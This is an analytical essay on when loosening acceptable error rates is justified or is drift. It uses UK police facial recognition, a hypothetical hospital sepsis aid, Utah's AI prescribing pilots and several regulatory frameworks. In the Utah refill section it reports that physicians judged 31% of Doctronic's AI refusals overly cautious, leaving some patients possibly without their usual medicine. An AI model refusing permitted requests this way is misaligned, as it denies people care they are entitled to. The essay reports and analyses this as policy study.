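The Home Office defends the lower threshold mainly by arguing that a match is intelligence and not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who looks again and must find other evidence before acting. If all of this works, a false positive wastes some staff time but harms nobody.

The comparison by eye is the weaker part of that defense. The software picks the most similar faces from 19 million photographs, so the wrong candidates also resemble the suspect. Operators have to reject them using the same information the software used, the face. If 41% of searches returned only wrong people, as in the first case above, operators would have about 10,000 such searches to reject each month. Even if they rejected 98% of them, about 200 wrong leads a month would reach investigators.

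Looking for other evidence is a much better safeguard, because a phone record or an alibi can contradict a face match, but it only works if investigators know they have to do it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian, summarizes an inspection report from November 2026. According to the inspectors, some investigators did not know that matches were intelligence and needed further enquiries. Others knew but checked too little, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff also submitted blurred images and images with several faces.

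The Home Office had requested this inspection after the laboratory's findings. By then the police had reissued their training and guidance to remind users of the manual checks. The inspectors' findings suggest that the reminder did not reach everybody. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't include a rate of lapses, so they may have been rare.

Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how the checks on a face match failed and police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers took him into custody. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They have now taken a second photograph, which he fears will lead to more false matches.

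His fear is reasonable, because only people whose photographs are in the database can be wrongly matched. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, which exposes the people pictured to a risk of false matches they should no longer face. Only a threshold so strict that it returned nobody would remove that risk completely.

According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, but this is weak evidence that there had been none. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complained after the inspection that police do not log their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without ever learning why. More such cases have come to light in the United States, through the courts and the press. At least nine wrongful arrests had been documented there by March 2026,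 according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, including that of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail.

So the defense justifies a somewhat lower threshold than police would need if they acted on matches directly, but the false positive rate still matters because some wrong leads go undetected, and these affect some groups more than others.

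The Home Office's longer-term answer is a new algorithm, which it says police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This may be an improvement, but the old algorithm also showed no significant demographic variation in false positives at settings of 0.85 and above. Bias depends on the setting as well as the software, and if forces find that the new algorithm gives them too few leads at the fair setting, they will face the same choice as in 2024. Even a very accurate algorithm can have different error rates for different groups. CaraComp cites research in which the best system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, though a ratio like that can come from two very low rates.

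### Live camera thresholds

Officers act on an alert from a live camera within minutes, so they and the person they stop find out right away if it is false. Someone falsely matched in a national database search may not find out until the police arrive at the door.

Some thresholds for live facial recognition are public. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, mentions a threshold of 0.6 for some systems. The government log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) lists 0.64 for cameras in the port of Holyhead. Each algorithm has its own scale, so these figures don't show that live cameras are more lenient than a database search at 0.8. The log also gives the watchlist size, the number of faces and the number of wrong alerts for each deployment, whereas even the threshold for the national database is not public.

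Across three of the Holyhead deployments, the cameras scanned 3,571 faces and produced one alert, which was correct. With no false alerts in a sample of that size, the underlying false-alert rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, close to the 0.1% ceiling in the College of Policing's guidance.

The Metropolitan Police has far more data. Ten of the 2,077 alerts that POST counts for 2024–25 were false, or about one in 200. The force also reported a single false alert from a trial in Croydon in which fixed cameras scanned almost half a million faces. It had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* came out, so outsiders could not check the claim.

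Low error totals can still hide differences between groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended its live cameras after a study found them significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups. This could happen without the cameras making more mistakes about Black people. If they correctly recognize a larger share of the Black people on a watchlist, they miss a larger share of everyone else on it, and a force that checked only its false alerts would not notice the difference.

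Officers can also introduce a difference between groups before any software runs. In South Wales, police sometimes photograph a person and search for a match on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those officers checked this way in 2025, against about 7% of the population, according to figures that Bot Mutiny attributes to the Guardian. The comparison is rough because the people officers meet on patrol are not a cross-section of the population. But the laboratory's estimates show that whom police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm.

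No law sets an accuracy standard for police facial recognition, and each force has taken its own approach, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, complained that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework".

### The planned British law

On November 4, 2026, the government announced that it would legislate on facial recognition and similar technologies. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use these technologies. A new independent body will take over the work of the existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office argues that the technology helps police catch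 thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and it wants the law to make new tools easier to adopt as well as safer.

Existing regulators have had trouble getting basic information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in the national database software only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO later audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, some about checks for accuracy and bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

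The new body could prevent a repeat of 2024 if forces had to report each threshold change to it, along with the expected effect on false positives and misses for each group. A standard that covered only the algorithm would not be enough, because the Cognitec software would have met a very strict limit on false positives in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.9, and police could then have run it at 0.7.

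## Telling justified revision from drift

Suppose a hospital's sepsis aid missed 20% of cases last year and 28% this year. Drift in the hospital's standard could explain the increase, but so could at least four other causes.

| Explanation | What happened at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Data drift | It began to admit patients whose sepsis looks different, and nobody changed the settings |
| Recalibration | The scores had overstated patients' risk, and staff corrected them, so fewer patients now reach the 10% threshold |
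| New cost judgment | Doctors concluded that false alarms do more harm than they had thought, and raised the threshold from 10% to 15% |
| Planned relaxation | A plan written before launch allowed a higher threshold after six months of good results |
| Drift | Staff raised the threshold slightly on several busy days and never lowered it again |

The hospital can check for data drift by running the current aid on last year's patients. If it still misses 20% of them, the patients have changed. If it misses 28%, somebody changed the aid's scores or threshold.

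To tell a recalibration from a new judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, the hospital can look at patients who only just trigger an alert. Suppose its written policy is to alert at a 10% risk. If 7 in 100 of these patients had sepsis before the change and 10 in 100 have it now, staff have brought the aid back into line with the policy. If the share rose from 10 to 15 in 100, the policy itself has changed, and managers would be misrepresenting a value judgment if they called it a recalibration. By the formula in the section on costs, the hospital used to treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and now treats it as less than six times as bad.

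A new cost judgment, a planned relaxation and drift could all leave the hospital with the same threshold, so no calculation can tell them apart. They differ in what people knew, decided and wrote down.

Data drift can also lead to drift in the standard for acceptable errors. Managers don't choose a change in the hospital's patients, but once they notice the extra misses it causes and leave the threshold alone, they are tolerating those misses. If they never record a decision to tolerate them, the hospital's standard has loosened by default.

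### Four tests for a change

A change to the acceptable error rate is more likely to be justified if someone recorded it, new evidence about the growing error came before it, someone answerable to the people harmed approved it, and there is a condition for reversing it.

A useful record of a change gives the old setting, the new one, the reason, and a forecast of which error will grow and by how much. Without such a record, a series of small changes can escape notice. Organizations can falsify records, as U.S. Bank did with its minutes, and a manager can invent a reason. The forecast matters because an auditor can check a year later whether, for example, the miss rate rose from 5% to 6% as predicted.

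To justify a looser threshold, an organization needs evidence about the type of error that will increase, because the benefits are usually obvious without a study. Nurses notice fewer alarms within a day, and a lender notices its new customers. The Tondo team met this requirement by reviewing tuberculosis results for each band of scores before accepting a higher threshold. Memorial Sloan Kettering met it only in part when it silenced pain alerts after surgery, because it had a clinical reason but no count of missed complications.

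A new judgment about how bad an error is can rest on evidence about the harm it does, even if nothing new is known about how often errors happen. It may also rest on no new evidence. A legislature might decide that jailing innocent people is worse than its predecessors thought. If it does so openly, the change isn't drift, but whether it is justified depends on whether the legislature had the right to make it.

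Approval matters because whoever sets a threshold often doesn't suffer from its errors. For example, British police chiefs restored a looser face-matching threshold in 2024 after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. Approval is the hardest of the four tests to apply, since the people harmed may be strangers to the organization, such as applicants a lender has never met. A regulator or an elected official can stand in for them. A compliance officer whose bonus doesn't depend on the result is a weaker substitute, though a better one than a sales director.

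Finally, because errors can go unnoticed under a looser threshold, the organization needs to decide beforehand what finding would reverse the change and who will look for it. The condition should be specific, such as restoring the old threshold if a monthly check of 200 unflagged cases finds more than four real ones, rather than a promise to keep the change under review. If 1% of unflagged cases are real, that rule would restore the old threshold needlessly in about one month in 20. If 4% are real, the check would reveal the problem in about nine months out of ten. Somebody other than the threshold's owner should enforce the condition, or it may be waived repeatedly, like NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings.

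Loosening that builds up without a record or evidence is drift by definition. A recorded, well-supported change that lacks proper approval or a way to reverse it is not drift, but it may be unfair and can easily become permanent. A change that passes all four tests can still set the wrong threshold, because a careful committee can weigh the harms badly, but other people can then find the mistake.

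### Utah's acne pilot

Planned relaxation is the hardest of the five changes to judge, because the organization commits to less checking before it has the results. For example, on October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer medical questions. The system scores the severity of the acne and either chooses from a list of approved topical treatments or refers the patient to a clinician.

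According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the last stage, physicians review a sample each week. News reports differ on when the middle stage ends. It covers the first 500 prescriptions according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026), but roughly the next 500 patients according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

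If we treat a prescription as a flag, a false positive is a prescription the patient should not have received. Each stage loosens the checks on these errors, even if the system's own threshold stays the same.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter stages. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time and the system has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. (A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to block the prescription or pass the patient to a person.) In the next stage, reviews take place weekly, after the fact. The last stage requires monthly samples of at least 10%.

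According to news accounts, a company seems to complete a stage just by treating enough patients. According to the state, its results must also meet every benchmark before it can advance. Only the state's version passes the evidence test, because the number of patients treated doesn't show how well the system worked.

### The rule of three

Suppose the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases. The true error rate need not be zero. If it is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance at 5%:

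(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | Rules out error rates above about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

"Rules out" here means that a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than one time in 20. (The section on unseen errors gave a limit of about 0.74% for 500 clean cases because it used a stricter standard, one time in 40.) Rates below the limit remain quite possible. A system that made a serious error in one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in its first 100 cases.

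If physicians recognize only 80% of the errors they see, finding no errors in 100 cases rules out error rates above about 3.7%. The rule also applies only to patients like those already treated. If 15 of the first 100 patients had dark skin, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 18% for them. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the program might one day accept patients as young as 13. The count would have to start again for teenagers, because results from adults don't show how well the system works for them.

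Nolla does expect some ordinary disagreements. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At a disagreement rate of 4%, the chance that physicians would approve all of the first 100 prescriptions is under 2%. If they did approve all 100, the state should ask whether they were checking carefully.

Meeting a 95% pass mark is also weaker evidence when there are few cases. A system with which physicians disagreed 8% of the time would have an 18% chance of passing on 100 cases and about a 3% chance on 300. The state's requirement of "hundreds of cases" is therefore much better than a requirement of the first 100 patients.

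### Do the stages match the harm?

For acne creams, the stages seem a reasonable safeguard against common, mild errors. A poor choice would usually irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient can stop using the cream. A run of 100 cases without an error is probably enough to let the system act first and have physicians check the next day.

The stages can show much less about rare, serious errors, such as prescribing a drug to a pregnant patient who should not take it, or treating a dangerous skin condition as acne. If such an error happened to one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in 500. Utah would need about 3,000 cases without one to rule out a rate above one in 1,000.

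Physicians could keep reviewing every prescription for 3,000 patients, but that would be expensive for a treatment this mild. Testers could learn more by sending the system thousands of simulated patients who each have a reason to be refused, instead of waiting for a few to turn up. The outside auditors whom the state requires to stress-test the safeguards could do this. Fadul told KSL that the company tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. If none produced a serious error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the serious error rate. But the company's own test cases may be easier than real ones, such as a blurred photograph from a patient who has forgotten to mention a medicine.

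Sampling in the last stage isn't a strong safeguard against rare errors. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100. If 1% contain a serious error, the sample will include at least one such error in about 63% of months. If 0.1% do, that falls to about 10% of months. The number of patients also matters, since an error rate of 0.6% would mean three wrong prescriptions among 500 patients but 300 among 50,000.

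### The refill pilots

Utah's earlier pilots renew existing prescriptions, but some of the drugs can do far more harm than an acne cream. One company, Doctronic, started with a list of nearly 200 drugs, including blood thinners and heart medicines. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every renewal for the next 1,000 after it is issued, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

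The original gate of 250 renewals counted all medications together. If only 20 of those renewals were for blood thinners, a run with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 14% for that group. The state now requires each group of medications to reach 250 renewals before it can advance, which lowers that figure to 1.2%. It also removed two drugs from the list. These changes were recorded, and they tightened the limit on wrong renewals.

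The agreement lists what the company has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks, so the company can hardly fail on these measures. A later pilot for psychiatric medicines, run by Legion Health, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

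Doctronic's early results show how much room for interpretation there is without a numeric standard. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as correct whenever either of two physicians approved it. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. Neither figure would meet Legion's standard, though the two pilots cover different drugs.

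Physicians also judged that 31% of the AI's refusals were overly cautious, and one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI refused about 280, of which about 87 were overly cautious and 193 were not. The 87 are a reason to loosen the setting, but to meet the evidence test, the company should first show how many of the other 193 the new setting would approve.

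Checking can also loosen. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes review of the next 1,000 patients. The 10% may be a misunderstanding. If only 10% of cases were reviewed, finding no errors in the second phase would rule out error rates above 3% instead of 0.3%, and people told only that the phase was complete would not know the difference.

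### Approval and reversal in Utah

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still reviewing every refill and notes that the board's role is only advisory. Physician review is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't support moving to the second, when the AI's decision would reach the pharmacy before a physician reviewed it.

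Public officials with no financial stake approve these pilots, which is better than leaving the decision to the company. But the legislature asked the AI office to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The office has since set up a working group with the medical board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot. The board still can't stop a pilot by itself. It is less clear whether the pilots need federal approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

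Utah has strong provisions for reversal. A company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. The state can also end an agreement at any time for any reason. These provisions would catch a sudden failure but not necessarily a slow one. If agreement in the monthly samples fell from 96% to 94% to 92%, no single event would trigger the return to full review. The state could fix this by adding a rule, such as returning to full review if agreement falls below 95% two months in a row.

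As the state describes it, the acne pilot is therefore a justified planned relaxation, with better provisions for reversing it than most of the earlier cases had. Its main weakness is that passing the early stages could convince people that the system won't make errors that are too rare for those stages to detect.

### Rules that require such tests

Some regulators, and some engineers, already require parts of this.

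| Control | What it fixes | Who chooses any number |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance of 2011 | A procedure | The bank |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Neither, in any enforceable sense | The bank |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | A procedure | Mostly the developer |
| FDA change control plan | A procedure, and often numbers | The manufacturer, with the FDA's agreement |
| Error budget | A number and a procedure | The organization |

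In April 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. They asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers test it, to monitor it in use, to compare its forecasts with what happened, and to test it again after important changes. The guidance set no error rates. While it was in force, U.S. Bank ended its below-threshold tests and TD Bank left its monitoring largely unchanged for years. These two failures show that a bank could drift a long way under the guidance, but not that the guidance was useless, since nobody knows how many other banks it kept from drifting.

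In April 2026 the regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), says the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

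Examiners can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law (KPMG, 2026), but by then the harm has begun, and a test for drift should catch drift before then. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, though it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that used an AI agent to clear money-laundering alerts would therefore find nothing in it about how many wrong clearances to tolerate. The regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

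The European Union's AI Act has a longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, emergency triage and several police uses, but not the detection of financial fraud. Article 9 requires developers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test it against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. Article 14 requires that people can oversee and override the system and that they know about automation bias. Article 15 requires accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, which the developer must declare in the instructions. Article 72 requires monitoring after sale. None of these articles sets a maximum error rate. The closest to a fixed number is Article 14's rule that two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, and the law can exempt police from that rule.

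Writing down a threshold before testing stops a developer from choosing whichever threshold its product passes. It protects less against loosening by a customer, because a bank, for example, may not need a new assessment if it moves its cut-off within the range the instructions allow.

Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, gives August 2, 2026 as the general starting date for the high-risk rules, with some deadlines a year later. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and policing, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An organization should check which date applies to its system. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent organizations from loosening their acceptable error rates.

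The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorized in 2022, are the closest thing in law to planned relaxation. A manufacturer seeking approval for a medical device can describe the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results are good enough. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a maker of sepsis software might promise to release a retrained model only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of patients is at least 85%.

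How much decline that promise allows depends on its wording. If the plan allowed each version's sensitivity to be up to two percentage points lower than the last, five updates could reduce it from 90% to 80% without breaking the promise. If every version were compared with the original instead, sensitivity could fall no lower than 88%. Even a well-written plan binds only the manufacturer, so a hospital that can adjust its own threshold may still drift. There seems to be no study comparing devices with and without such plans.

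Software engineers use a simpler method called an error budget, which Google popularized for keeping online services reliable. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. If the service gets a million requests in that time, the target allows 1,000 failures. After that many, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets the target again. The team agrees on both the number and the condition for reversal in advance, so people don't have to argue about them under pressure.

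A hospital could do the same with misses. If it sees 200 sepsis patients a month and tolerates a 5% miss rate, its budget is 10 misses, and an eleventh would return the threshold to its earlier setting. But while computers count failed requests automatically, a hospital has to search for its misses, and it could stay within budget by searching less thoroughly. Engineers also treat an unspent budget as permission to take risks, which is sensible for a website but much less so for patients. Teams can always raise their own budgets, too, and the evidence that error budgets work comes mostly from the experience of engineers who use them.

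### The harm from rigid thresholds

A serious objection to all these tests is that they make thresholds hard to change, and a bad threshold does harm every day it stays in place. Doctronic was overly cautious in refusing 87 of every 1,000 requests. Those requests came from people asking for a medicine they already took, and some of them may have gone without it. A rule that requires evidence before every loosening can also be impossible to satisfy when, as in lending, the evidence comes only from trying the change.

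An organization can let its standard slip by keeping its threshold fixed. If a hospital's patients change, for example, the old threshold may produce twice as many misses. The tests should protect the tolerated error rate and the process for changing it, not a particular threshold.

These standards should apply whether a revision loosens or tightens the acceptable error rate. A manager who wants a "safer" setting should provide the same evidence about the people it will harm. Lenders can get the missing evidence from a small random trial like Monedo's.

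In an emergency there is no time for a trial, so an organization can let staff change the threshold at once, provided the change expires after, say, 30 days unless somebody produces evidence for keeping it. Under this rule, the Tondo team could have raised its threshold on the afternoon its laboratory fell behind, and would then have had a month to find out which patients it was missing. A small clinic with nobody to do the analysis might still have to go back to a threshold it rightly believes is wrong. Exempting such a clinic would leave its patients with the least protection against drift, so it needs help from a regulator or a larger hospital instead.
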